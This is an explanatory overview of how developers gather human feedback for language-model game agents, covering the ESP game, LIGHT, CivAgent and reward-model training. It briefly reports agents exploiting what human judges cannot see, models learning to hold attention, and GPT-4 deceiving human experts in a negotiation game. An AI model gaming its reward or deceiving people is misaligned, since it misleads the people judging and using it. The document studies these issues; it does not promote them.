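# Collecting feedback on language-model agents from people who play games with them

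## How play can produce feedback for an AI system

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An LLM agent is a program built on such a model that takes actions or holds conversations in pursuit of a goal. In a game, the agent may be a character, an opponent or a partner, such as an innkeeper who answers whatever the player types or a teammate who takes spoken orders. Playing a game leaves a record of what everyone did, and many people play without pay, so some researchers and companies use games to collect human feedback, meaning anything people do that is used to train or judge a model. They disagree about who the players should be, how the wish to entertain affects the data, and what players should know before they start.

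### What an LLM agent does in a game

*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent as a loop around a central language model. A perception interface converts the game's state into a form the model can read. A memory system keeps recent events readily available and stores older ones. The model reasons about what to do, and an action interface converts its answer into a move the game accepts. The move changes the game, and the loop repeats. The hardest part of the loop varies with the genre. An action game needs fast responses, while a role-playing game needs a character whose personality stays consistent over a long story.

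PUBG Ally, a computer-controlled teammate for the shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds, is a recent agent of this kind. Krafton, the game's South Korean publisher, opened it to players for a two-week test in June 2026. According to NVIDIA, whose software it uses, speech recognition first turns the player's voice into text. A small language model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) then works out a response from the words and the state of the match, and speech synthesis voices it. Krafton planned to refine the agent using data and opinions from the test, according to Inven Global's *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds Launches AI-Powered 'Ally Duo' Mode on the 17th*. By late July, the company's chief executive had told investors that an upgraded version based on players' reactions was in development, according to Moon Young-soo (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24.

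A company can train agents for some games without outside players. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) notes that the strong agents for StarCraft and Dota, two competitive strategy games, learned from wins and losses that code could calculate. No such code exists for a request like "put the ball close to the box", where the speaker almost certainly wants the ball next to the box, even though the closest place is inside it.

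Players can also find faults that automatic checks miss. *CriticaLLM* (2026) used a language model as game master, who in a tabletop role-playing game narrates the world and decides what the players' actions lead to. A second model acted as judge and rejected moves that broke the rules. In a questionnaire, players found most of the judge's rejections legitimate, and most said the game master kept to the theme and told a coherent story. But a majority also said the game master often failed to understand the intentions behind their actions, and most felt that their choices had only a slight effect on the game. A rule-checking program would have found little wrong with those sessions, because only the players knew what they had intended.

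### Four kinds of data from one session

Suppose Ana spends an evening playing a game in which she must persuade a ferryman, played by an LLM agent, to cross a river before dark. Her session yields four kinds of data.

The ferryman has complained about his shoulder, so Ana begins by typing that she has no money but will do the rowing. Her line is a demonstration, a record of what a person did in a particular situation, which a model can learn to imitate. Corrections are demonstrations too. If the game let Ana rewrite one of the ferryman's lines, her version would show a model how to play the ferryman.

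Halfway through, the game shows Ana two possible replies from the ferryman and asks which is better. She prefers a gruff refusal to a polite paragraph about river safety. Her choice is a preference vote, in which a user picks the better of two model answers. It belongs with ratings such as stars or a thumbs-up. The French government's website compar:IA, documented in *compar:IA* (2026), uses the same method outside games. A visitor types a question, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and can react to single messages or vote on the whole conversation. The site names the models only after the visitor has given feedback.

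Ana reaches the far bank on her ninth turn, and the program records her victory without asking her anything. The result is a matter of fact, but its meaning is open to interpretation, because a ferryman who agreed to every request would have given her the same victory in a duller game.

Ana then starts another round. Designers summarise such decisions as a continue rate, the share of finished rounds after which a player starts another, or as retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) discusses a wider class of implicit feedback, such as hesitation or tone of voice. Giving this feedback takes no extra effort, but it is hard to interpret because it varies from person to person. Continued play is also hard to interpret, since Ana may have started again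 because she enjoyed talking to the ferryman or because she had an hour to fill on a train.

Only the vote interrupted Ana's game, and it was the only time she knew she was judging a model. The other three kinds of data accumulate whether or not the player thinks about them. This makes them plentiful, but it also causes much of the argument over quality and consent.

### From replies and ratings to a trained model

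Demonstrations are the simplest kind of feedback to use. The developer makes pairs from a conversation, each containing the conversation up to some point and the line a person produced next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make that line more probable given the conversation before it. Training on Ana's lines would make the model better at playing travellers. To improve the ferryman this way, the developer needs people who play ferrymen or who correct the model's lines when it plays one.

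Ratings and votes are used less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out behaviour, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that having people supply every reward by hand doesn't work because they struggle to give consistent numbers, their time is expensive, and the agent needs far more rewards than they could provide. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and use its scores as the rewards.

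With preference votes, the training usually works as follows. The reward model gives each answer a score r. A formula turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person would choose A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers of the kind that people compared.

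The agent then plays on its own, the reward model scores what it does, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. As the agent changes, it gets into situations that nobody has judged yet, so developers collect new judgements from people and repeat the cycle. The agent can also learn to exploit what the judges cannot see, because it earns reward for anything that looks right to them. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward model failed to capture the behaviour people wanted because they watched flat video and could not judge depth.

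Google DeepMind's 2022 project took these steps inside a game. Its researchers built a virtual playhouse full of furniture and toys, where two avatars could move about, handle objects and chat. They first recorded people playing together and trained agents to imitate them. Without that stage, the agents moved at random and talked nonsense, so human judges had nothing useful to assess. Next, people gave the agents instructions, and judges marked the moments when an agent made obvious progress or mistakes. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks and used it to train the agents. The project collected more than 25 years of real-time interaction from hundreds of participants.

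The gain over imitation was large. In live sessions where people set tasks for the agents and judged the results, the agents trained with reinforcement learning reached 92% of the success rate of human players. For one hard task, building towers, the researchers ran the cycle twice. The imitating agent succeeded 28% of the time, the agent after one round 57%, and the agent after two rounds 72%, compared with 61% for people. This further improvement from a second round of feedback is the main argument for a retraining loop, which means releasing an agent, collecting data from its users, retraining it and releasing it again. Some authors call this a "data flywheel". The playhouse, however, was a research environment with participants whom the researchers had brought in for the study. PUBG Ally has since brought an agent that talks and acts into a commercial game, where people come to play and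 have no obligation to help the developers.

### The ESP game

People hoped to get useful data from play before language models existed. In August 2003, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University put the ESP game online. It became the model for what people now call games with a purpose, which are designed so that playing them produces data someone needs. The ESP game produced labels for photographs. Programs then could not reliably recognise what a picture showed, so search engines guessed from file names and nearby text, and a search for pictures of a car returned a map of Chicago as its first result.

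*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes a game in which a server pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. The players cannot see each other's guesses or send messages. Each types words until both have typed the same one, which becomes a label for the image. For example, if one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse", the label is "purse". The players then score points and move on to the next image, with two and a half minutes to label up to fifteen.

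The game rewards players for matching each other's words, and the instructions tell them only to think like each other, not to describe the image. But the image is all they have in common, so the easiest way to match is to name something in it. A match is also evidence that the label is correct, because two people who cannot communicate will seldom choose the same irrelevant word.

On its own, this rule would fill the database with general words like "man" and "picture". The designers therefore made each agreed label a taboo word that later pairs could not use for that image, which pushed them towards more specific labels. They also planned for organised cheating, such as a website telling everyone to type "a" every time. Random pairing makes it unlikely that two cheaters meet, and a sudden fall in the time that pairs need to agree would reveal cheating on a large scale. The server could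 then pair players with recordings of earlier, honest games until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

In the first four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80% of them played on more than one day, and 33 played over a thousand games each. Each pair of players produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that at this rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could give one label to each of the 425 million images then in Google's index within 31 days. By July 2008, about 200,000 players had produced more than 50 million labels.

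The labels did well in two limited tests. In the first, fifteen people who had never played looked at twenty images with six labels each. They said they would use 85% of the words to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and found 1.7% unrelated to it. In the second, another fifteen people wrote their own descriptions, and the three words they used most for each image were all among the game's labels. But the twenty images came from the 1,023 that had collected more than five labels, a tiny and heavily labeled fraction of the total, and all thirty participants were between 20 and 25 years old.

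Programs can now describe photographs without this kind of help, but the matching rule is still the standard for judging later games. It is hard to apply to LLM agents because it needs two people to respond independently to the same thing. Two players can see the same photograph, but Ana's conversation with the ferryman happened only once, with one player. A developer can show the transcript to a second person and compare the two verdicts, but that person is reading and rating the conversation rather than playing.

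### Finding players, and what is in dispute

Developers have found players in three ways. Some build a game for the purpose and rely on people to play it unpaid, as with the fantasy role-playing game LIGHT. Others take an agent to people who already play a game together, as CivAgent's developers did with a strategy game. The rest pay participants, often crowdworkers who are paid by the task or the hour through an online labour platform. Some public games are designed to find faults by having players try to make a model break a rule.

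Three disputes run through this work, over engagement, quality and consent. Designers multiply what a game produces per hour by the hours an average player spends on it, because a game that nobody wants to play yields no data. But a model that learns from continued play may learn to hold people's attention at the expense of everything else. The dispute over quality is about whether people who play for fun answer more carefully than people who are paid, and whether either group resembles the wider public. Kaufmann and colleagues expected motivation to affect the quality of judgements, but knew of no study that had directly examined this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Consent was already an issue when Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced their game by asking what would happen if people labelled images "without realizing they were doing so". Their players supplied words like "purse",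 but a person who talks with a character for an evening reveals much more, and researchers disagree about whether accepting a game's terms of use counts as consent to that.

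## The case for unpaid players: a role-playing game that trains its own characters

The ESP game collected single words from its players. In 2020, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues at Facebook tried to collect whole conversations the same way. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* describes their fantasy role-playing game, in which models played the other characters and learned from the players. They argued that crowdworkers take part for pay rather than interest in the task, so their conversations may differ from those of people who want to be there. Research budgets also limit how much crowdworkers can write, while players carry on for as long as they enjoy themselves. And researchers can keep retraining a model on new conversations while it stays in the game, whereas a fixed dataset provides no new ones.

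The game LIGHT is the main evidence for this view because the team could compare players' lines with crowdworkers' lines from the same fantasy world. The team published a revised account of the study as *Dialogue in the Wild* (2021). Paid crowdworkers created the world's 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters, then acted out about 11,000 scenes with one another (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, 2019). The game's models first learned from 110,877 lines of this dialogue, written by 1,052 crowdworkers.

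### How an episode became training data

The game ran in Facebook Messenger. The researchers recruited players through Facebook ads aimed at people interested in online gaming and role-playing. Players agreed on entry that the researchers could use and publish what they typed.

Each episode paired one player with one model. The game gave each of them a character with a name and a backstory, described the place where they had met, and left them to act out the scene. They could talk about anything that belonged in a fantasy world, such as a sauce recipe from across the sea, but not pizza in Chicago. The episode ended after each had taken six turns.

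These models were simpler than today's LLM agents, which compose their replies. A LIGHT model chose the line that best fitted the conversation from a stock that people had already written. The researchers chose this method for safety, because they could remove offensive lines beforehand. They used models with 90 million and 622 million parameters.

Another model, acting as "dungeon master", scored the player's acting by ranking each line among candidate lines from the training data, according to how well it fitted the conversation, the setting and the player's character. A line in the top 100 earned four stars, one in the top 1,000 earned three, one in the top 2,000 earned two, and anything lower earned one. A leaderboard compared players' totals. Players who collected 11 stars in an episode also won a badge depicting one of the game's characters, and those who collected 16 won two. Shuster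 and colleagues admit that the score was noisy. A clever but unexpected reply could earn only one star, because the model ranked likely lines higher.

When an episode ended, the player could take the same character to a new place, stay and wait for somebody new to arrive, start again with two new characters elsewhere, or stop. An earlier version of the game had offered only one way to continue. With the same model, offering three raised the rate at which players continued to the next episode by 3.3 ± 1.6 percentage points.

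For retraining, the researchers kept only the lines players had written, each with the conversation leading up to it. They assumed that an interested player would reply sensibly even when the model had just said something foolish. These lines were unusually useful because players and models in LIGHT took their roles from the same cast, so a person who played a thief was showing the model how to play one. Ana's lines to the ferryman, by contrast, would have taught a model to play travellers, not ferrymen.

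The team went through the loop three times. The Round 1 models were trained only on data from crowdworkers. The Round 2 models were also trained on 50,982 lines that players had written to the Round 1 models, and the Round 3 models on another 180,010 lines written during Round 2. Several models were in the game at once, and the program chose one at random for each episode, so the researchers could compare continue rates without worrying that one model had been assigned keener players.

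### What the players' lines added

By the time the researchers froze the dataset, 13,188 people had played. The training portion held 41,131 episodes, with 230,992 lines by players and the same number by models, or about three episodes and 18 lines per player. The crowdworkers had written about 105 lines each, so the game provided much less data per person, though from far more people.

The researchers tested each model by showing it a conversation and having it pick, from twenty options, the line the person had actually written next. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of models from each round on conversations they had not trained on.

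| Source of the test conversations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, in locations the model had met in training | 87.12% | 87.65% | 87.72% |
| Crowdworkers, in new locations | 82.43% | 82.70% | 83.48% |
| Players | 81.61% | 84.60% | 87.63% |

Accuracy on players' conversations rose by six points. On crowdworkers' conversations, it rose by only about one point in new locations and 0.6 points in familiar ones, although the training set had tripled. A larger model that composed its own replies, which the team tested but never put in the game, showed the same pattern. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the kind of conversation used in the test.

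The players' test set and most of the Round 3 models' training lines came from Round 2 of the game. The test set contained only complete episodes in which the player had earned at least nine stars. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts lines from the same pool of players, particularly those whose lines the dungeon master had already rated as fairly predictable. That is the right measure for a company that wants to improve characters for its own players, but the results are weaker evidence that players' lines make better training data for other purposes.

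Crowdworkers' lines remained useful even when players' lines were available. With training sets of equal size, a model trained on players' lines scored 83.59% on held-out player conversations, while one trained on crowdworkers' lines scored 80.63%. Using all the players' lines raised the score to 85.95%, and combining both sources raised it to 87.2%.

Shuster and colleagues also checked their decision to discard the models' half of each conversation. Training on the models' lines instead of the players' cut accuracy on players' conversations from 86.05% to 73.96%, so the models' lines were not yet an adequate substitute.

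### What the lines cost

The most striking claim for the game is that each player's line cost only about a fifth as much as a crowdworker's. A model trained on all the crowdworkers' lines reached 80.63% accuracy on players' conversations, and the researchers could match that with players' lines for less than an eighth of the money. If they had spent the cost of the whole player dataset on crowdworkers' lines instead, a model would have reached only about 77.5%.

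A footnote in *Dialogue in the Wild* makes the price per line less impressive. The researchers divided the cost by 462,000 lines, but models wrote half of them, and those lines were not used in training. If only the lines people wrote are counted, each cost about two fifths of the crowdworker price. Players also wrote shorter lines, averaging 11.9 words to the crowdworkers' 18.3, so a word from a player cost about three fifths as much as a word from a crowdworker. The eightfold saving does not depend on how lines are counted, but it comes from the test on players' own conversations, which favored data from players.

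These figures all cover the cost of advertising the game but not of designing, building or running it, and the team reports only ratios, not sums of money. Whether a game is cheaper overall depends on how much data it produces. Suppose a crowdworker's line costs $1, a player's line costs 40 cents in advertising, and the game costs $100,000 to build. The game saves 60 cents a line, so it pays for itself after about 167,000 lines. At those prices, crowdworkers would be cheaper for a project that needs 20,000 lines, but a game could save money on a million if enough people play it. LIGHT also began with characters, places and dialogue from earlier paid work, which a new project would have to buy or write.

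The price of crowdwork is uncertain too. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and language models decide whether "they" means one person or several, 23 of 41 crowdworkers gave answers too poor to use. The researchers had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students, recruited more carefully, cost $68.75 per 100 examples. If LIGHT's crowdworkers had been this unreliable, the game would have looked even cheaper by comparison. But the paid students also cost less than the crowdworkers, so poor results from a labour platform are not by themselves an argument for unpaid players.

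### Why players left the better model

The researchers meant the continue rate to measure whether people preferred the retrained models, and on the whole people did. This table gives the Round 2 rates for models that the researchers had also trained not to repeat earlier lines of the conversation. They had further adjusted some of these models to favour specific replies over bland ones.

| Training data and adjustment | Small model | Large model |
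|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' lines | 72.2% | 69.9% |
| Crowdworkers' lines, with the adjustment for specific replies | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| Crowdworkers' and players' lines | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| Crowdworkers' and players' lines, with the adjustment for specific replies | 75.2% | 71.8% |

Each figure has a margin of about two points either way, so any single comparison is weak evidence. Averaged over the models, training on players' lines raised the continue rate by 1.3 points, with a margin of 0.7. Training against repetition raised it by 2.6 points, and the adjustment for specific replies raised it by 2.5. Neither of these engineering changes needed new data, but each raised the rate more than the first 50,982 lines from players did. The team did not report continue rates for the Round 3 models, which were trained on more than four times as many of these lines.

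Small changes in the continue rate still have some effect on cost. If a fraction c of players continue after every episode, the average player completes 1 / (1 − c) episodes. At 72.2% that is 3.6 episodes, and at 73.5% it is about 3.8, or roughly 5% more conversation from the same advertisement. Shuster and colleagues hoped that a better model would keep people playing longer and so make the next round of data cheaper, and at Round 2 this effect was present but small.

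The larger model did better on automatic tests, but surprisingly, its continue rate was 3.2 points lower on average than the smaller model's. To find out why, the researchers paid crowdworkers to hold about ninety conversations with each model and flag its faults. The larger model contradicted itself in 3.0% of its lines, compared with 3.9% for the smaller one. It got its character or location wrong in 5.3% of lines, compared with 9.1%, and strayed off topic less often. But the crowdworkers flagged 5.3% of its lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% for the smaller model, and its lines were two words shorter on average.

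The researchers concluded that players will forgive mistakes in a conversation that is still fun, but will not stay for a dull one. Their crowdworkers also gave each conversation an overall score for how much fun it had been and whether they would have another like it. The two models scored nearly the same, 3.67 and 3.69. Players who were free to leave had shown a difference that did not appear in the paid crowdworkers' overall scores, and this may be the study's best argument for watching players. The finding also shows why selecting models by continue rate alone is risky, since a team that did so would have chosen the model that more often got its own character's identity wrong.

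But accuracy and enjoyment do not have to conflict. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied a model that wrote its own lines after training on LIGHT's crowdworker dialogue. It took on the wrong identity in 6.45% of its lines, for example by announcing that it was the thief when it was playing the guest, which spoiled about 35% of conversations. Their best methods cut these mistakes by nearly 65%, and human judges found the improved models more engaging.

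### Daggers, quests and hugs

The claim that players' conversation is more natural than crowdworkers' rests mainly on a comparison of how often each group used particular words. Players wrote "stab" 8.5 times as often, "dagger" 6.1 times and "quest" 5.4 times. They were also more affectionate, writing "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times. They wrote "goodbye" four times as often, which suggests that their conversations came to a proper end, and "ur" 93 times as often. Crowdworkers wrote more about peasants, fields and villagers, and used "harvest" 1.8 times as often as players.

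Shuster and colleagues take this to mean that players want excitement, while crowdworkers will calmly discuss last year's harvest or taxes. That is plausible, and it matters to game builders because a model trained only on conversations about crops will be a poor partner for a player who wants to fight. But stabbing isn't obviously more natural than talking about farming. The advertisements went to people who liked role-playing games, so the data show how those people play.

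The two groups also differed in ways other than pay. The crowdworkers had talked to one another, while the players talked to models. The players also used Messenger, where people often abbreviate, and earned stars for their lines. Any of these differences could have changed the vocabulary. To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would have to put paid and unpaid people in the same game with the same models, which the LIGHT study did not do.

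More recent work supports the narrower claim that a game can draw out language that is rare in other conversations. For *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 11.5 hours of speech between people solving puzzles together in the video game Portal 2. The players described complicated positions in space, repaired misunderstandings and invented their own terms, all of which are rare in most existing collections of dialogue. No AI agent took part, but the study is evidence that a shared problem changes how people talk, whatever their reason for taking part.

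### Whether to discard the careless players

Some players made little effort, and the researchers could identify them by the stars the dungeon master awarded. A completed episode scored six if every line earned the minimum, and 83.7% of episodes scored higher. Another 4.0% scored below six because the player left before the end.

The researchers sorted the players' lines by episode score, took 10,000 from each level, and trained a model on each batch together with all the crowdworkers' lines. The higher the score, the better the resulting model predicted players' conversations. But discarding the low-scoring episodes from the full dataset made the model worse. Removing the unfinished, low-scoring episodes lowered accuracy from 87.06% to 86.69%, and removing everything below nine lowered it to 85.38%. The test conversations all came from episodes that had scored nine or more, which should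 have favoured a model trained only on such episodes, but the additional data helped more than the filtering did.

Later studies disagree about whether this holds for modern models. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on conversations between people and ChatGPT. When a user asked for a change, the model rewrote its previous answer accordingly and then learned to prefer the rewrite. This improved its results in a test based on individual users' preferences by 2.5 points without filtering, and by 23.4 points when a reward model removed bad rewrites. The results probably differ from LIGHT's because even a lazy line from a LIGHT player was something a person had said in that situation, whereas a confused request in the ChatGPT data can produce a worse answer, which the model then learns to prefer.

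*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports more favourable results for unfiltered data. Its method learns from a user's next message, without ratings. It used 14,000 real conversations and improved a model on all four benchmarks in the main test. With completely uncurated conversations, the model still became better at following instructions, but slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Whether careless contributions do harm seems to depend on how a developer uses them, so LIGHT's result does not show that checks can be skipped in general.

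### What became of LIGHT

The game is no longer running as a research project. Facebook Research's *LIGHT* page describes it as a game the team "originally hosted" live, and the owners archived the code in October 2023. The players' conversations are still available, and all 41,131 training episodes can be downloaded from ParlAI's *LIGHT* page. Meta, formerly Facebook, used them in training BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters.

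*Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021) used a version of the dungeon master, the model that had awarded stars to players, as a reward model to train agents that pursued quests in the LIGHT world. An agent earned a reward when its line was among those the dungeon master ranked as most likely.

Members of the same team went back to crowdworkers when they wanted conversations among three people, because LIGHT had always paired a player with a single model. For *Multi-Party Chat* (Wei, Shuster and colleagues, 2023), they paid more than 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a labour platform, to act out 10,917 group scenes in the LIGHT world. They trained the workers first and checked their submissions.

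They trained the same model first on crowdworkers' pair conversations, then with players' lines added, and then with the new group scenes added as well. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the words people really wrote. Adding players' lines lowered perplexity on players' conversations from 15.87 to 14.08. On group conversations, it barely changed, from 17.46 to 17.44, until adding the crowdworkers' group scenes lowered it to 13.25. In both this study and the original one, the data that helped most was the data that resembled the test, which came from the game for conversations with players and from crowdworkers for group conversations.

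Enthusiasts have also collected conversations from unpaid people without building a game. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes how members of an online role-play community donated their past chats with characters on the website Character.AI so that volunteers could train open models. The collection holds 25,940 conversations and more than a million messages, over twice as many messages as LIGHT's. Half the conversations have ten turns or fewer, but the longest has 11,491. The characters lean heavily towards anime, fantasy and action because the community does, and nobody checked every log. Gosling and Dale did not compare the data with crowdworkers' writing, so the project shows that people will donate such data but not how its quality compares.

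No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used modern models to repeat LIGHT's comparison, which put unpaid players' lines and crowdworkers' lines from the same game through the same training process. The nearest work is a study of chat by Jin and colleagues, which restates LIGHT's argument and shares its last author, Jason Weston. They say that annotators judge isolated answers in artificial conditions, while real users show what they want by asking again, correcting the model or giving up. In their data, 26.5% of users' messages gave feedback to try to get a better answer. Learning from 1,268 users also worked better than learning from ten users who supplied the same amount of data. This result favours LIGHT's pattern of many players who each say little.

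But their experiment did not include a model trained on paid annotators' judgements of the same conversations. The conversations were also not quite natural enough to support the argument. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced the answers with another model's, so the users' complaints referred to answers that were no longer there.

Meta has since moved partly away from the LIGHT view. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which Weston also co-wrote, describes 15 versions of a model for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which the company retrained to increase engagement. One experiment supports LIGHT's case for fresh data from live use. A model trained on conversations with its latest predecessor increased the activity of engaged users by 10.6% more than one trained on conversations with older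 versions. The public supplied most of the situations used in training, but for the main reward the team relied on trained annotators, whose job was to compare replies and rewrite bad ones, because signals from ordinary users remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

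## The case for joining an existing game community

LIGHT's researchers had to build a game and then advertise for people to play it. Researchers can instead put the agent into a game that people already play. The players know the rules and the game already keeps score, so researchers without a commercial product might be able to afford to retrain the agent repeatedly.

*Digital Player* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the Chinese games company NetEase, makes the fullest argument for this approach. The team observes that companies seldom share the conversations their chatbots collect, because the data are valuable, and that other researchers struggle to pay for their own. In response, the team presents CivAgent, an LLM agent that leads a country in the strategy game Unciv, and CivSim, a research version of the game.

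### What Unciv offers

Unciv is a free, open-source imitation of the Civilization series. Each player leads a civilisation from the ancient world to the information age by founding cities, researching technologies, making treaties and fighting wars. Wang and colleagues say it has millions of active players. A match can last for days, so people have trouble finding friends who will play one to the end. Fuxi AI Lab's *CivAgent* (2024), the project's public description, presents the agent as a substitute for those friends. This is probably the best part of the argument, because it gives players a reason to take part that is unrelated to research.

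Strategy games also suit language models. A match has only a few leaders, so the developer pays for few calls to the model, and a turn-based game can wait for a slow answer. Conversation is useful too, since players can bargain, threaten and lie. Fuxi AI Lab contrasts this with games in which a character can't act on its ideas. For example, a character may decide to poison a rival, but nothing will happen if the game has no poison and no animation for using it.

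The game has a built-in score that gives a civilisation 10 points for each city, 3 for each unit of population, 1 for each tile of territory and 40 for each wonder (a building that only one civilisation in the world can have), all adjusted for the size of the map. It adds 4 points for each technology, or 10 for a "future technology", and a tenth of a point for each point of military strength. Researchers can use this score to compare two agents at any turn without asking anyone's opinion. But military strength can make up much of the total. In one example from the paper, Rome has 1,027 points, of which 473 (46%) come from its military strength of 4,733. An agent could score well by recruiting soldiers and still be tiresome to play against.

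Wang and colleagues cite two scientific games as precedents. In Foldit, 57,000 players produced results that matched or beat those of algorithms, and more than 26,000 people contributed RNA sequences through EteRNA. However, scientists built both games for research, so the precedents are better evidence for using unpaid players than for joining an existing game. Scientists could also check the answers in both games, but they can't calculate whether a diplomat seemed human.

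### Negotiating through Discord

CivAgent reads the game's save file rather than the screen. Software extracts what its civilisation is allowed to know, such as the state of its own cities, its treaties, and any foreign armies in sight. The model also receives recent news, the last 20 lines of dialogue and actions, and lessons stored from earlier matches.

Every five turns, the model assesses its rivals' goals, makes plans, and chooses up to three diplomatic actions, such as declaring war, proposing a defence pact, or asking one country to help attack another. Before choosing, it can run a simulator, at about ten turns a second, to compare the likely results of war and peace. The game's original rule-based program still moves the soldiers and workers. The whole process adds about five seconds to each turn.

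Unciv has no chat, so the team added conversation through Discord, a messaging service popular with people who play games. Suppose Ana, the player from the ferryman example, now leads Egypt. She sends her match's ID to an administrative bot, a program that runs inside Discord, which opens a channel for the match. The channel is for announcements and group discussion, but Ana can also message Rome privately. She offers Rome gold to attack Greece. The model playing Rome accepts, refuses or bargains based on the state of the match and her likely motives. If they agree, the program carries out the deal in the game.

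Ana can rate how rational each of the agent's decisions was, and the administrative bot sometimes asks her to score how human the agents seem. The server stores her answers with the save files and conversations from every turn. If she rates Rome's refusal low, a developer can check whether the refusal was foolish or Rome had an army half the size of Greece's.

Using Discord has drawbacks. Ana has to conduct her diplomacy in a second window, and a player who never opens it leaves a record of moves but no conversation. The bot's questions also interrupt the game, as the preference vote did in her conversation with the ferryman. A developer who hears only from players willing to answer may get a misleading picture of the others.

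CivAgent is also less a part of Unciv's community than the argument implies. To play with it, people have to download the lab's version of the game on a Windows or Mac computer, connect to the lab's server, and choose one of six civilisations. For CivSim, the researchers also changed the rules. Conquest is the only way to win, countries can sign research and defence treaties from the start, and each new military unit costs its city one unit of population. A country can make peace one turn after declaring war, rather than ten as in the original game.

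These changes make it easier to test agents, but they remove the science and culture victories that some players enjoy. So although Unciv has millions of players, the lab still has to persuade them to switch.

Fuxi AI Lab first promised players a version with Discord chat for early July 2024, then for early August. A copy of the project page from December 2024 still listed it as forthcoming. According to the page, the server will collect players' save files and chats anonymously, and the lab will use the data only for non-commercial work to improve the AI. The paper mentions consent forms but does not reproduce one.

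### What the CivAgent team tested

Wang and colleagues invited a hundred players to an internal trial, and say it showed that a low-cost data flywheel was feasible. They do not report ratings, playing times, costs or how many people came back, and they acknowledge that they ran no experiments on using human feedback to improve the agent. The team got a hundred people to try the system, but the trial does not show that Unciv's regular players would do the same, or that their feedback would make CivAgent better. LIGHT's researchers, by contrast, retrained their models on players' lines and measured the difference.

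The researchers left human players out of the reported tournaments so that other teams could repeat them. Four versions of CivAgent played 50 matches against each other, each leading one civilisation and using GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. The version with a single prompt averaged 17.6. Breaking its decisions into steps raised the average to 18.2, and adding the simulator raised it to 24.9. The full version, which also learned from earlier matches, averaged 39.2. The four averages add up to about 100, so they are probably shares of the civilisations' combined score.

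Most of that gain in playing strength came from the simulator and the agent's own past games, neither of which needed people. Human players would matter more for the other goal, getting the agent to negotiate and behave like a person.

Human experts took part only in two smaller games. In the first, a buyer and a seller each had a secret price limit, and they had up to four rounds to agree on a price. The buyer's score was the share of the gap between the limits that the buyer won. If the buyer would pay up to 100 gold and the seller would accept as little as 60, a price of 70 gave the buyer 75%. Experts buying from GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, scored 70.6% on average, while GPT-4 scored only 41.3% when it bought from experts. Wang and colleagues say that the models had not mastered tactics such as maximum pressure.

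The second game tested deception. One side made up a false message about the match, and the other side had to decide whether to believe it. GPT-4 deceived the experts 73.9% of the time, and the experts deceived it 47.4% of the time. The researchers say the result needs further validation. One weakness of the design is that every message was meant to deceive, so a player who distrusted everything would have won every round. In a real match, that player would never have formed an alliance.

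### What strangers add

Agents have since become much stronger at some games. *Hearthstone Battlegrounds* is an online strategy game in which eight players compete for the highest place. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes how LLM research agents developed a program that played it against people on the game's live server. The program reached a rating of about 15,000, within the server's top 100. Over its last 20 leaderboard records, it did better than each of the ten highest-rated players on every statistic the researchers compared.

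The existing community made this test possible. It supplied skilled opponents, and the 29 whom the researchers could find on the leaderboard had a median rating of 13,294. A public tracker already recorded every player's rating changes and estimated finishing places from them, so the researchers could compare the program with people by the same measure. But these figures do not show whether opponents enjoyed the match or thought they were playing a person.

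Without a community, researchers may have to play the games themselves. *RuleSmith* (2026) used LLM agents to adjust a strategy game's rules to balance its two factions. To compare the agents with people, three of the paper's authors each played 40 games against them. They beat the smaller model in 55 of 60 games and the larger one in 48 of 60. They did not know which model they were facing, which reduced the effect of their expectations. But three people who know a project well cannot show how newcomers will play, and their opinion of the game would count for little.

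*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) gathered more varied evidence from fifteen outsiders, who played against three kinds of agent. In the first, a language model chose the strategy and a controller trained by reinforcement learning carried it out. The second used only reinforcement learning, and the third followed a behaviour tree, a set of rules that a designer writes by hand.

| Agent | Participants who found it the most human-like | Share of games it won against people |
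|---|---|---|
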